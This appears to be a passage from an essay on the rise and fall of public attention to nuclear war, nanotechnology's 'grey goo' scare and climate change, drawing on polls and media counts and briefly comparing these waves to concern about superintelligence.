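Boyer's next explanation for the silence is the "peaceful atom". Officials promised cheap power and medical wonders, and he thinks these hopeful images offset the frightening ones. By his own account, though, the American nuclear power programme gained momentum only in the mid-1960s, too late to have started the silence. Weart's theory, as Physics Today summarises it, is nearly the opposite, that people anxious about nuclear war redirected their anxiety towards reactors. Boyer's explanation fits the 1960s better, while Weart's fits the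 late 1970s, when students campaigned against nuclear power plants.

Deterrence is the weakest of the five. Civilian experts had made nuclear strategy too specialised for ordinary people to follow, and its main conclusion, that neither side would attack if each could destroy the other even after being attacked, was reassuring. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, gave the best-known statement of this doctrine in 1967, three years into the silence. The doctrine was still American policy when the public became afraid again in the 1980s.

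The remaining explanations are Vietnam and the student radicals of the New Left. The war clearly drew attention away from nuclear weapons, much as Hilgartner and Bosk's model of competing problems would predict. In July 1966 the board of SANE, the main American group against nuclear testing, discussed disarmament briefly as item 9 on an agenda otherwise devoted to Vietnam and related matters. Three years later the group dropped the word "Nuclear" from its full name. One student group in Wisconsin had switched to Vietnam as early as autumn 1963, but the Student Peace Union disbanded before the war's major escalation in February 1965. The silence about nuclear weapons also continued after the war. In 1976 the editor Norman Cousins, a founder of SANE, remarked that hardly anyone still talked about nuclear stockpiles as the world's main problem. Boyer adds that the New Left had broken with groups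 like SANE before 1965 because it found them stuffy and cared more about poverty and civil rights. This explains why activists left the issue better than it explains why the public lost interest.

The timing suggests that the test ban let attention fall, and that Vietnam and the thaw with Moscow kept it down. *Nuke Pop* (2016), a website about nuclear war in popular culture, instead attributes the initial fall to the missile crisis, which it says scared most Americans into "a panicky avoidance of the entire subject". The crisis and the treaty were eleven months apart, so the polls can't show whether fright or relief caused the decline. The euphoria that Boyer describes in the newspapers of 1963 makes relief seem more likely.

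### The freeze movement, 1980 to 1984

Peace Magazine gives three reasons for the revival: contamination from nuclear power plants renewed old fears, the end of the Vietnam War freed peace groups to return to the bomb, and the Cold War resumed. The Reagan administration's attempts to reassure the public then made these fears worse. *Remember! it's Only a Movie!* (Overpeck, 2012) quotes a defence official, Thomas K. Jones, as saying that Americans could survive a nuclear war in ditches covered with doors and dirt "if there are enough shovels to go around".

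Campaigners wanted both superpowers to freeze the testing, production and deployment of nuclear weapons. By 1982 as many as eight in ten Americans favoured a freeze in polls, although a similar share doubted that the Soviet Union would keep to one. In June 1982 a crowd marched through New York to a rally in Central Park. Boyer puts the crowd at over 500,000, while Overpeck says only "hundreds of thousands". In Western Europe, hundreds of thousands marched against new American missiles that NATO planned to station there.

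It is less clear how many people expected a war. Overpeck cites a poll from late 1981 in which three-quarters of Americans expected one within a few years. But the psychologist Fiske (1986) reviewed more than 50 studies in *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War* and concluded that the average person thought a nuclear war fairly unlikely within ten years. The average estimate of the chance of one over a lifetime was one in three in a Pittsburgh survey and one in two in a Chicago survey. The 1981 poll therefore looks like an outlier or the result of an unusual question.

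Fiske also found that people's beliefs about nuclear war had changed little in four decades, except that the share who rated their own chances of survival as poor rose from about 40 percent in the 1950s to about 70 percent in the 1980s. Most people told pollsters that the prospect was frightening, but they seldom thought about it and did nothing about it. As with pollution, the main thing that rose and fell was how often people thought about the subject.

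The fear of a war between the superpowers had largely gone by 1991, when the Soviet Union dissolved. Powell found in a master's thesis that survey expectations of nuclear war peaked in 1982. In March 1983 Reagan proposed a shield against missiles, soon known as "Star Wars", which Boyer says undercut the freeze campaign. Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader two years later and relations improved. When Boyer taught a seminar on nuclear weapons in 1988–89, a student who had gone to the Central Park rally with her mother remembered a crowd of 50,000, a tenth of Boyer's figure. Several others said their earliest nuclear memory was an episode of the sitcom *Happy Days* about a fallout shelter.

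### Viewers of *The Day After*

On 20 November 1983 the ABC network broadcast *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on the American Midwest. About 100 million people watched. Nuclear freeze campaigners expected the film to win converts, and conservatives feared it would. The date was known in advance, so researchers could question people before and after the broadcast.

*Before and after the day after* (Crossen, Smith and colleagues, 1986) reports random national telephone surveys conducted before and after the film *The Day After* on the evening it was broadcast. Views on arms and nuclear war did not shift. The only surprise was a small gain in support for Reagan, similar to the gains presidents get in a crisis. Because the surveys covered a single evening, they would have missed any slower change in opinion.

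For *Fallout From The Day After*, Schofield and Pavelchak (1989) surveyed households two weeks before the film *The Day After* was broadcast and questioned the same people again afterwards. In the second survey, respondents thought about nuclear war more, rated their chances of surviving it lower, and had less wish to survive it. They also felt less able to prevent it, yet were more likely to say that they intended to do something. Many of these changes appeared across the whole sample, including people who hadn't watched, which suggests that the publicity had an effect as well as the film. The Soviet Union's walkout from talks on missiles in Europe, three days after the broadcast, may also have contributed.

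Fiske drew on dozens of studies of the film, with samples ranging from single classrooms to the whole country and interviews held minutes to months afterwards. The studies repeatedly found no effect on the policies people preferred, which had little room to change because 77 percent already supported a mutual freeze. People thought more about nuclear war, but this faded after several weeks. Fiske also reports no change in how likely people thought a war was or in their sense of political influence, though Schofield and Pavelchak found changes in both.

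The film may have mattered most to Reagan, who saw it at Camp David a month before it aired and wrote in his diary that it "left me greatly depressed". Craig (2023) argues in *The Day After* that the events of that autumn, including the film, led to a "stark reversal" in Reagan's rhetoric and policy. Overpeck sees no immediate effect, since Reagan went ahead with deploying the missiles in Europe.

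### Attention and the number of warheads

The US government has since declassified its yearly warhead totals. The Soviet figures below are rounded estimates by outside researchers.

| Year | US warheads | Soviet warheads | Attention in the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 299 | about 5 | fading after the first wave |
| 1959 | 12,298 | about 1,000 | 64% name war as the most urgent problem |
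| 1965 | 31,139 | about 6,000 | 16% name war |
| 1969 | 27,552 | about 10,500 | 2% name nuclear war among the top problems |
| 1982 | 22,886 | about 34,000 | over 500,000 rally in New York |
| 1991 | 19,008 | about 30,000 | low since the late 1980s |

Public attention did not follow the number of warheads. Between 1959 and 1965 the American and Soviet arsenals together nearly tripled, while the share of Americans who named war as the country's most urgent problem fell by three-quarters. The American stockpile peaked in 1967, when the public was paying little attention to nuclear weapons, and the Soviet stockpile peaked in about 1986, when the nuclear freeze movement was already in decline.

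Warhead totals measure how destructive a war would have been, not how likely it was. Boyer acknowledges this, and concedes that the drop in fear after 1963 had "a certain rational basis" because US-Soviet relations had improved. Public attention followed visible tension much more closely than it followed warhead totals. It was high during the crises over Berlin and Cuba, and again in Reagan's first years. Hidden danger did not have this effect. In November 1983 the Soviet military came close to mistaking a NATO exercise for the start of a nuclear attack, but the public did not know about it.

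Attention to nuclear war fell less in fiction than in polls. *Nuke Pop* counts between 1 and 7 works about nuclear war a year from 1927 to 1945, between 7 and 35 a year from 1946 to 1979, and between 30 and 85 a year in the 1980s. If the baseline before 1946 is taken as 4 works a year and the later peak as 35, fiction kept at least about a tenth of the increase during the lull in public attention. The largest spikes came in 1985 and 1987, several years after the New York rally, perhaps because books take time to write and publish.

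### What the waves left behind

The scientists' campaign of the 1940s did not win the treaty it sought, but the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* and the Federation of American Scientists still existed during the later waves of public attention.

Historians give public attention the most credit for the test ban of 1963. Boyer writes that fear of fallout, once activists had organised it, played "a crucial role" in the pressure for a treaty. The treaty addressed that fear by keeping most fallout out of the air, but it did not limit the number of bombs. The arms-control specialist Bernard Feld later called it an ecological blessing but "an arms-control disaster". The scare also contributed to the environmental movement. Big Think's *The Historic Roots, and Impacts, of Our Nuclear Fear* reports, from Weart's book, that the magazine *Environment*, published by the biologist Barry Commoner, began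 as *Nuclear Information*.

Governments did not need public attention for every agreement. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 and the first limits on American and Soviet missiles, in 1972, both came when public attention to nuclear weapons was low. By then, diplomats and arms-control officials were working on the problem with or without public protests.

Writers disagree about who deserves credit for the 1987 treaty, which abolished the superpowers' intermediate-range missiles. Peace Magazine gives activists much of the credit for nuclear restraint. Some historians of the Reagan presidency leave out the freeze movement and point to Reagan's own hatred of nuclear weapons. Boyer's account of the thaw centres on Gorbachev. The strongest evidence for the protesters' influence is that Reagan first proposed giving up these missiles in November 1981, a month after at least 250,000 people had protested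 against them in Bonn. But the Soviet Union rejected the offer for years and agreed only under Gorbachev, after the mass protests had ended.

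## Nanotechnology, 1986 to 2010

Nanotechnology means working with matter at the scale of nanometres, or billionths of a metre. Between 2000 and 2004, several prominent people warned that it might destroy life on Earth. By 2010, the US government was spending about seven times as much on it as in 2000, manufacturers were using it in sunscreen and stain-resistant clothes, and the warning had almost disappeared from public debate. Unlike nuclear arsenals, which existed and were often growing when people stopped talking about them, the machines behind the nanotechnology scare did not exist.

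### Grey goo

The American engineer Eric Drexler popularised both the technology and its nightmare in his book *Engines of Creation* (1986). He proposed "assemblers", machines the size of large molecules that would put atoms in place one after another and so build almost anything that chemistry allows. One assembler would be uselessly slow, so it would first have to build more assemblers. Drexler worked out how fast this could go. If a machine copies itself in 1,000 seconds, and the copies do the same, ten hours is enough for 36 doublings:

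2³⁶ ≈ 69 billion machines

In less than two days they would outweigh the Earth, if they did not run out of raw material long before.

Bacteria multiply in the same way, but scarce food and competitors stop them. Drexler feared that artificial machines might be tough enough to escape those limits. In a passage that *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* quotes, he imagined omnivorous "bacteria" that could "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". He called this the "gray goo problem", though he noted that the machines need not be grey or gooey.

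The wider public took little notice for more than a decade. In January 2000 President Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative, which coordinates research across federal agencies, and suggested that the technology might one day fit the Library of Congress into a device the size of a sugar cube. Federal spending rose from about $270 million in the 2000 budget year to about $460 million in 2001.

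### The warnings of 2000 to 2004

The most famous warning came two months after Clinton's announcement. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, an essay for *Wired* magazine, Joy (2000) argued that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology were "threatening to make humans an endangered species". Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, traced his unease to a chance meeting with the inventor Ray Kurzweil in a hotel bar in 1998. He argued that nuclear weapons had required rare materials and the resources of a state, whereas the new technologies required mainly knowledge, so a small group could cause a catastrophe. He added that their products could copy themselves, so one mistake could spread. He concluded that scientists should give up some lines of research. Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, replied that the developments were inevitable and called for ethical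 guidelines and oversight instead.

Joy's essay started a debate in Germany, at least among readers of the arts pages. The *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung*, a leading German newspaper, printed it that June and followed it with a series of articles. *Risk Perception of Nanotechnology* (Zimmer, Hertel and Böl, 2010), a study for Germany's risk assessment agency, found that opinion pieces and interviews made up 16.5 percent of articles on nanotechnology in nine German publications in 2000, compared with 6.9 percent over the whole period from 2000 to 2007.

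Michael Crichton's thriller *Prey*, published in November 2002, brought the idea to a larger audience. In the novel, a swarm of tiny machines escapes from a laboratory in the Nevada desert and hunts people. In April 2003 British newspapers reported that Prince Charles had asked scientists to discuss the danger of grey goo. He later denied ever using the phrase. That June the British government asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering to examine nanotechnology.

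Their report, in July 2004, shifted the discussion from self-copying machines to nanoparticles, tiny grains of ordinary substances that can behave differently from larger pieces of the same material. The experts discussed self-copying machines in an annex, where they wrote that nobody had any idea how to make one at any scale. They were more worried that nanoparticles might harm people who breathed them in. They recommended that regulators treat nanoparticles as new chemicals, and that industry avoid releasing them into the environment until more was known.

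### Drexler against Smalley

By then Drexler had lost much of his standing among chemists. His main opponent was Richard Smalley, who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a football-shaped carbon molecule and had testified to Congress in favour of the nanotechnology initiative. Both men wrote for the September 2001 issue of *Scientific American*. In *Machine-Phase Nanotechnology*, Drexler (2001) predicted that the tiniest robots would revolutionise manufacturing. Smalley argued that such robots could never work, for two reasons.

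He called the first "fat fingers". A chemical reaction depends on all the atoms around it, so an assembler would need many arms to control them. The arms would themselves be made of atoms, so there would be no room for them. He called the second "sticky fingers" because an atom would often bond to the arm carrying it and would not come off.

Drexler answered in open letters, which the magazine *Chemical & Engineering News* published with Smalley's replies in December 2003. He wrote that assemblers would not need a finger for every atom. They would hold reactive molecules in the right position and let them react by ordinary chemistry, much as the ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins, does. Smalley replied that ribosomes work in water, and that a machine of that kind could never make steel or silicon crystals. He asked what chemistry Drexler's machines would use if they did not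 use water. Drexler said that mechanical arms would position the molecules, as in a factory, and that no liquid was necessary. Smalley thought Drexler had avoided the question, and ended by accusing him and his followers of having "scared our children".

Nobody had an assembler to test, so the letters could not settle the matter. In 2006 a committee of the US National Research Council concluded that the eventual abilities of such machines could not be reliably predicted. Smalley had still won politically, as the federal programme funded new materials, electronics and medicine, and very little work on assemblers. The programme's supporters also had a motive for wanting the grey goo scenario dismissed, because it is harder to get funding for a technology that people think could end the world.

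Drexler himself then helped to remove the fear of runaway self-copying machines. *Safe Exponential Manufacturing*, which he published with Chris Phoenix in June 2004, argued that molecular manufacturing did not require machines that could copy themselves in the wild. It described a desktop factory that could not escape, because its arms would be fixed in place and its raw materials and instructions would be supplied from outside. University of Toronto Magazine summarised another of their points, that natural chemicals are too varied for a runaway machine to feed on everything.

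The Institute of Physics announced the paper in a press release titled *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004). The title overstated the paper's argument, and runaway replicators were, in the release's own words, "theoretically possible according to the laws of physics". Drexler and Phoenix had argued that nobody would make one by accident and that industry had no need for them. In *You have been 'grey gooed'*, Drexler (2004) complained that the scare had hampered rational debate and distracted people from serious questions such as strategic competition between countries. But newspapers had a simple story that the man who thought of grey goo had taken it back.

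### Newspaper coverage by year

Gorss and Lewenstein, whose work Zimmer and colleagues summarise, looked at 620 articles from three American newspapers and the Associated Press between 1986 and June 2004. They found a rapid increase in coverage, most of it about benefits throughout. The German study has the clearest yearly figures for what came next. It counted articles mainly about nanotechnology:

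| Year | 2000 | 2001 | 2002 | 2003 | 2004 | 2005 | 2006 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Articles | 200 | 233 | 215 | 199 | 248 | 216 | 215 | 170 |

Coverage in 2007 was 31 percent below the 2004 peak. The count starts in 2000, so it has no earlier baseline from which to work out the share of the rise kept. If the same publications had printed almost nothing on the subject beforehand, they would have kept about two-thirds of the rise, which is a slow decline rather than a collapse. (Google's search figures are no help here, because they begin in 2004, after most of the warnings.)

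Zimmer and colleagues had to read the articles to get these numbers. A search for words beginning with "nano" had produced 6,450 results, but only 1,696 were about nanotechnology. The others included stories about the iPod nano, doping tests measured in nanograms, and Fatos Nano, the prime minister of Albania. A raw word count would have been nearly four times the correct figure, and more coverage of the iPod nano would have raised it further.

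Even a health scare did little to change the amount of coverage. In March 2006 a German spray called "Magic Nano" made people ill, although it turned out to contain no nanoparticles. The nine publications ran 215 articles on nanotechnology that year, one fewer than in 2005.

In the United States there was less public attention to lose. The Wilson Center's *Nanotechnology Doesn't Make News* cites a survey of 2004 coverage, conducted by the media analyst Laing, which found that more than half of American items appeared in the business pages. About 71 percent mentioned a benefit and 24 percent a risk, most often the risk that investors might lose money. Much of this coverage showed the enthusiasm that the hype cycle describes. British newspapers were closer to the grey goo story, but according to Zimmer and colleagues' summary, Anderson, Allan, Petersen and Wilkinson found that only 11 percent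 of 344 British articles from April 2003 to June 2004 concentrated on risks, compared with 38 percent on opportunities.

Sharon Friedman and Brenda Egolf's *A Longitudinal Study of Newspaper and Wire Service Coverage of Nanotechnology Risks* covers 20 American and 9 British newspapers and two wire services from 2000 to 2009. It found an average of 36.7 articles a year "for both countries". Chemistry World's *Newspaper articles are generally positive about nanotech, according to latest analysis* takes this as the number in each country. Even on that reading, each American paper would have averaged fewer than two articles a year. The main topics were runaway technology, scientific studies and regulation, and regulation became more common over time.

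Journalists kept writing about risk after Drexler retreated. The Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies' *Nanotechnology Regulators Make News* reported that American stories focused on risk rose from 36 in 2005 to 57 in 2006. But toxic particles never became a large story of their own. Anderson, Brossard and Scheufele (2012), in *News coverage of controversial emerging technologies*, traced the reaction to a 2009 scientific paper that linked nanoparticles to the deaths of Chinese factory workers. Although the paper was new, alarming and controversial, English-language print media almost entirely ignored it, while online media gave it more space.

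### How many Americans had heard of it

The polling firm Hart Research asked Americans by telephone how much they had heard about nanotechnology. Hart Research's *Awareness & Impressions of Synthetic Biology* (2013) gives the whole series, in percentages of those questioned:

| Year | Sample | Heard a lot | Heard a lot or some | Heard nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 1,014 | 10 | 30 | 42 |
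| 2007 | 1,014 | 6 | 27 | 42 |
| 2008 | 1,003 | 7 | 24 | 49 |
| 2009 | 1,001 | 9 | 31 | 37 |
| 2010 | 1,000 | 13 | 34 | 33 |
| 2013 | 804 | 9 | 31 | 39 |

Public awareness of nanotechnology fluctuated, with a high point in 2010, but showed no lasting rise or fall. In Pew Charitable Trusts' *Nanotechnology and Synthetic Biology* (2009), the scientist Andrew Maynard said awareness had "barely moved a nanometer" despite billions of dollars of investment and more than 1,000 products on the market. The same kind of question did detect a change in awareness of synthetic biology (the redesign of living organisms), where the share who had heard a lot or some rose from 9 to 22 percent between 2008 and 2009.

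The General Social Survey's *nanotech* question, worded nearly the same as Hart's, shows a similar trend at a lower level. In its raw counts, 100 of 1,862 people had heard a lot about nanotechnology in 2006, 80 of 1,489 in 2008 and 23 of 452 in 2010. That is about 5 percent each time, half of Hart's figure for 2006.

Comparing results from different pollsters can therefore create a false trend. In 2012 a Harris poll found that 5 percent had heard a lot about nanotechnology, and IEEE Spectrum's *Public Awareness of Nanotechnology Continues to Dwindle* presented this as a further fall from Hart's 10 percent in 2006 and 6 percent in 2007. But Nanowerk's *Nanotechnology awareness may be low, but opinions are strong* (2012) notes that Harris had questioned 2,467 people online. When Hart asked again by telephone a few months later, the figure was 9 percent.

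All these polls came after the main warnings, so they can't show how many people were frightened in 2003, but they make it unlikely that many ever were. Four years after *Prey*, more than four in ten Americans had heard nothing about nanotechnology, even though the Wilson Center's *Public Awareness of Nano Grows* reported that awareness had nearly doubled since 2004. Grey goo worried scientists, officials, novelists and Prince Charles, but most of the public had never been interested in it.

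The public's calm about nanotechnology had little to do with reassurance. In Hart Research's *Awareness Of And Attitudes Toward Nanotechnology And Federal Regulatory Agencies* (2007), only 6 percent thought the risks would outweigh the benefits, but 51 percent had no opinion. After interviewers read out a short description of the risks and benefits, 22 percent expected the risks to be greater. Among people who had heard nothing about nanotechnology before, the share rose from 4 to 31 percent. The description mentioned harmful particles and invisible surveillance devices but not self-copying machines, so by 2007 even a pollster describing the dangers of nanotechnology could leave out the one that had made it notorious.

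### What faded and what lasted

Attention to the extinction scenario faded first, and press interest in nanotechnology declined more slowly after 2004. Federal spending on the US National Nanotechnology Initiative did not fall with them, and reached about $1.9 billion in 2010. The part spent on health, safety and environmental research grew from about $35 million in 2005 to about $90 million in 2010. In 2009 the European Union passed a law requiring cosmetics companies to label nanomaterials in their ingredient lists.

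Fear of grey goo probably contributed a little to the safety research. Prince Charles intervened two months before the British inquiry, which put nanoparticles on the regulators' agenda. Public alarm similarly helped produce the test ban of 1963, which addressed one part of the danger people feared. With nanotechnology, the measure addressed a different danger from the one that had caused the alarm.

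The word had also changed meaning. Drexler had used "nanotechnology" for building things with assemblers. The federal initiative applied it to almost any work with structures between about 1 and 100 nanometres across, including pigments, coatings and computer chips. People who saw the word on a bottle of sunscreen had no reason to associate it with the end of the world. The US government has used "super intelligence" for all AI since September 2026, and this could likewise make the term less frightening as people get used to seeing it applied to everyday software.

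### Nanomachines and superintelligence

In both the grey goo and superintelligence scenarios, a technology that can make more or better versions of itself grows beyond human control, and people might not get a chance to recover from the first mistake. Joy warned about both in his essay, since the robots he feared were more intelligent than people. Both technologies could also bring enough money and national advantage to give their backers reasons to play down the danger.

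The largest difference from AI is that no one ever built a self-copying nanomachine, or even a crude assembler that might have been a step towards one. Interest in grey goo depended entirely on essays and novels, and when the writers turned to other subjects, no new event revived it. By contrast, more than a billion people use AI, and each more capable model gives journalists a new reason to ask how capable AI will become.

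Drexler's retreat would also be hard for frontier AI labs to repeat. He could drop the dangerous feature from his plans because a factory that stays on a desk is just as useful as one that can survive in a forest, and probably more so. But the ability people fear in superintelligence, to outthink them, is the one the labs are trying to sell. A lab could promise to control or delay that ability, but it could hardly say that its customers don't need it.

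Even so, a booming AI industry would not by itself keep people thinking about superintelligence. Nanotechnology prospered for years after people had forgotten the doomsday predictions about it.

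## Climate change, 1988 to 2026

Climate change has faded from the news several times since 1988 and so far has always come back. It had three main waves of attention, from about 1988 to 1992, 2006 to 2009 and 2019 to 2023. American newspapers covered it more heavily in each wave than in the one before. By early 2026, worldwide coverage had fallen to roughly half its record level or less, although the planet kept warming.

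### The summer of 1988

In 1981, 38 percent of American adults said they had heard or read about the greenhouse effect. When pollsters described the problem, nearly two-thirds called it at least somewhat serious, but most of them would never have brought it up themselves, according to the American Institute of Physics' *The Public and Climate Change Since 1980* (2026).

The first wave of public attention to climate change began during the drought of 1988. James Hansen, a climate scientist at NASA, had testified to Congress in November 1987, but reporters had paid little attention. He told Senator Timothy Wirth's staff that a hearing might get more coverage in hot weather, so they held the next one on 23 June 1988, a day when Washington reached a record temperature. Hansen testified that he was 99 percent sure a long-term warming trend was under way. Crops were already failing, and that summer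 Yellowstone National Park burned and the Mississippi fell so low that barges could not move.

American newspapers published ten times as many articles on global warming in 1988 as in 1987. By September, 58 percent of Americans had heard of the greenhouse effect, and members of Congress introduced about 32 climate bills.

Then the weather returned to normal, and the winter of 1989 was particularly cold. How much of the rise in attention lasted depends on the measure. Climate listings in the *Readers' Guide*, an index of magazine articles, tripled between the spring and autumn of 1988 and stayed at that level for years. Newspaper coverage fell from its summer peak, but the American Institute of Physics reports that it then fluctuated around a much higher average than in the early 1980s. Scientists also stayed interested, and leading journals such as *Nature* and *Science* went from publishing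 perhaps one or two significant climate articles a year to almost one a week.

### From Kyoto to Copenhagen

In December 1997 governments met in Kyoto to negotiate the first treaty with binding limits on greenhouse gases. American television ran about a dozen stories on global warming from July to September that year and well over 200 from October to December. The coverage disappeared as quickly as it had grown, and public opinion as a whole remained almost unchanged.

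The second main wave was longer and had several causes. Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005. In 2006, former US vice president Al Gore released his documentary *An Inconvenient Truth*, and the economist Nicholas Stern published a study for the British government on the costs of climate change. In 2007, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) issued its fourth assessment of climate science.

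*Media Attention for Climate Change around the World* (Schmidt, Ivanova and Schäfer, 2013) has the best measurements of this wave. It found 152,125 articles that mentioned climate change in 37 newspapers from 27 countries between 1996 and 2010. The table gives these as a percentage of all the articles those newspapers published.

| | 1997–2000 | 2001–2005 | 2006–2009 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 0.34 | 0.52 | 3.61 |
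| Indonesia | 0.17 | 0.30 | 2.76 |
| United Kingdom | 0.41 | 0.73 | 1.91 |
| United States | 0.31 | 0.42 | 1.37 |
| France | 0.17 | 0.47 | 1.20 |
| Germany | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.90 |
| India | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.58 |
| Average of all countries with data | 0.20 | 0.29 | 1.26 |

Coverage grew in all 27 countries. In most, it jumped in late 2006 or early 2007 and stayed clearly higher until the end of 2009, so Schmidt and colleagues concluded that attention had shifted to a new level as well as fluctuating. The American Institute of Physics, by contrast, says that the number of media reports fell almost as fast during 2008 as it had risen during 2006. Coverage did dip in 2008, but it was still higher that year than in any year from 2010 to 2018.

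The wave of coverage ended after the Copenhagen summit of December 2009, which brought one of the highest peaks in the study but did not produce a binding treaty. Schmidt and colleagues suggest that the financial crisis and frustration with the negotiations both contributed to the decline. Other researchers blamed newsroom job cuts, but this explanation is weaker because publishing fewer articles overall would not by itself reduce the share about climate change.

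### The record of 2021 and the fall to 2026

The third wave began in 2019, when millions of people joined the school strikes that the Swedish teenager Greta Thunberg had started. The pandemic interrupted it, and the Glasgow summit of November 2021 helped bring it to its peak.

The University of Colorado's Media and Climate Change Observatory has tracked media coverage of climate change since 2004, and its sources now span 59 countries. The observatory's *A Review of Media Coverage of Climate Change and Global Warming* (2025) ranks 2021, 2022 and 2023 as the years with the most coverage, in that order, followed by 2019, 2007, 2009, 2024, 2020, 2008 and 2025. Coverage was therefore closer to a three-year plateau than a single peak.

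Climate coverage in 2025 was 14 percent lower than in 2024 and 38 percent lower than in 2021. In December 2025, it was at its lowest in Europe since August 2016 and in North America since February 2018. According to the Media and Climate Change Observatory's *We hope for the best but we prepare for the worst* (2026), newspapers ran 42 percent fewer climate articles in January 2026 than a year earlier. The Observatory's *We live in troubled times* (2026) reports a 35 percent drop for the first five months of the year, though coverage rose slightly in April and again in May.

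How much of the third wave's rise has lasted? If coverage in 2021 counts as 100, it was 62 in 2025, and it would be about 40 in 2026 if the whole year were down by 35 percent. The review gives no figure for the years before the wave, but none of the years from 2010 to 2018 made the top ten, so all of them must have been below 62. That is enough to test some plausible baselines:

| Baseline before the wave | Share of the rise kept in 2025 | Share kept in 2026, at a level of 40 |
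|---|---|---|
| 30 | 46% | 14% |
| 40 | 37% | 0% |
| 50 | 24% | −20% |

Even with a baseline of zero, the share for 2025 could not exceed 62 percent. Monthly coverage was low in December 2025, which suggests that it has fallen to near its level before the wave and that little of this rise has lasted.

The conclusion changes if the comparison starts in the early 1980s, when newspapers hardly mentioned climate change. Because that baseline is close to zero, a level of 40 means that attention has kept about 40 percent of its entire rise. People could reasonably call the surge a fad if they first noticed the issue in 2019, or a lasting shift if they remember 1985.

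Some of the recent drop may come from the way the Observatory counts articles. It searches for "climate change" and "global warming", so it misses articles about wind farms or "net zero" targets that use neither phrase. The journalist Chris Mooney, in *The worrying question about climate journalism right now*, notes that reporters now write more about what the Trump administration is doing to science and scientists, and relatively less about the Earth. But a separate count also shows a drop. Truthdig's *Climate Coverage Plunges, Though Crisis More Dire Than Ever* reports that climate pieces made up 2.2 percent of news content from January 2021 to November 2024 and 1.2 percent from December 2024 to March 2026.

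*Media shied away from climate coverage in 2025 despite increased reader interest* (2026) describes coverage falling while reader interest rose.

### Tests of Downs's cycle

Climate change at first seemed to fit Downs's five-stage cycle well, from early neglect through alarm to boredom. Trumbo's *Constructing climate change* (1996) analysed a decade of articles in five American newspapers, discussed them in terms of the cycle, and described three phases that differed in whom reporters quoted and how they presented the problem. According to Schmidt and colleagues' summary of the results, coverage was low until 1988, peaked around the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro, and then declined. McComas and Shanahan, who studied the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* from 1980 to 1995, found that coverage rose sharply in 1988, peaked in 1989 and declined until 1994.

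Both studies stopped in 1995, two years before Kyoto. In *Climate change and journalistic norms*, Boykoff and Boykoff (2007) tracked coverage in four American newspapers and on three television networks from 1988 to 2004, and found peaks in 1990, 1992, 1997, 2001–2002 and 2004. They asked how Downs's model could explain the later peaks, and whether it was right to call such increases "spasmodic". They also objected to Downs's claim that the cycle comes from the nature of the problem, because global warming became steadily more serious while coverage rose and fell.

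Their alternative is Hilgartner and Bosk's model, in which problems compete for limited space and journalists' habits determine which ones get it. Reporters prefer personalities, drama and novelty, which a gradual rise in temperature lacks. In 1992, George H. W. Bush provided all three by keeping people guessing about whether he would attend the Rio summit, and American coverage rose substantially.

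Downs's cycle can account for some of this, since its final stage includes occasional revivals. It fits less well with 2006 to 2009 and 2019 to 2023, when climate change had supposedly passed through the cycle but attracted more attention than during the original alarm. The long gap after 2009 and the slump of 2026 fit the cycle better. Each study's conclusion about the cycle has depended heavily on the year its data ended.

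The fit also varies between countries. Brossard, Shanahan and McComas compared 530 articles published between 1987 and 1997 in the *New York Times* and the French newspaper *Le Monde*. The cycle was visible in the American coverage, but less clearly in the French. American journalists emphasised conflicts between scientists and politicians, while French journalists mostly followed events and international relations and presented a narrower range of views. The French pattern may have been less like a single rise and fall because international meetings continue even after readers lose interest, while a domestic dispute can become stale. In Germany, according to another study that Schmidt and colleagues summarise, coverage peaked in 1992 and then stayed above its earlier level. Newspapers in South America, Africa and Asia took up the subject later than those in Europe and North America, and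 their coverage stayed fairly constant after 2009.

### The finite pool of worry

Psychologists have proposed that people have a "finite pool of worry", so someone who becomes more afraid of one threat becomes less afraid of others. This idea resembles Hilgartner and Bosk's idea of limited space, except that the limit is on how much a person can worry rather than on how much fits on a front page.

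Attention to climate change appears to have fallen when other worries grew and risen when they faded. In the early 1980s, fear of nuclear war drew activists away from environmental causes. That fear was fading in 1988, and the American Institute of Physics suggests that this left people who wanted to reform the world free to turn to the climate. In 2009, during the worst recession in two generations, Americans told pollsters they were a little less concerned about global warming than before. But other things also changed in those years. The recession coincided with the end of a long burst of publicity and with a well-funded campaign against climate science, either of which could have reduced concern.

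The pandemic was a better test because it frightened almost everyone at once and had nothing to do with climate politics. *Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19 on UK climate change perceptions* (Evensen et al., 2021) surveyed the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and June 2020 and found little evidence that concern about climate change had diminished. *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry and Finite Pool of Attention Hypotheses* (Sisco et al., 2023) distinguished worry from attention and found evidence for a limit on attention but not on worry.

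News counts fit that distinction. Five leading American newspapers published only 297 climate articles in June 2020, and worldwide coverage that year ranked well below 2019, but it reached its record high in 2021. Such a quick recovery would be surprising if the virus had used up people's capacity to worry about the climate, but much less so if it had merely taken up space in the newspapers.

### What kept the issue alive between peaks

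The yearly UN climate summits, which began in 1995, have probably done the most to revive news coverage of climate change. Officials set the dates long in advance, so a peak in coverage during a summit is good evidence that the summit caused the coverage and not the reverse. Schmidt and colleagues found such peaks in many countries. When Indonesia hosted the 2007 summit in Bali, its newspapers gave climate change 3.2 times as much space as in the six months before and after, while the average elsewhere was 1.4 times as much. Campaigners also save much of their effort for these weeks.

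Climate summits do not always bring more news coverage. During the November 2025 summit in Brazil, the five American newspapers published 362 climate articles, fewer than in any other month of that year except May. The Trump administration had sent no representatives, so the newspapers lacked their usual story about what the United States would agree to. Worldwide, coverage increased slightly. Governments have also held AI summits since 2023, and coverage of those may depend just as much on who attends.

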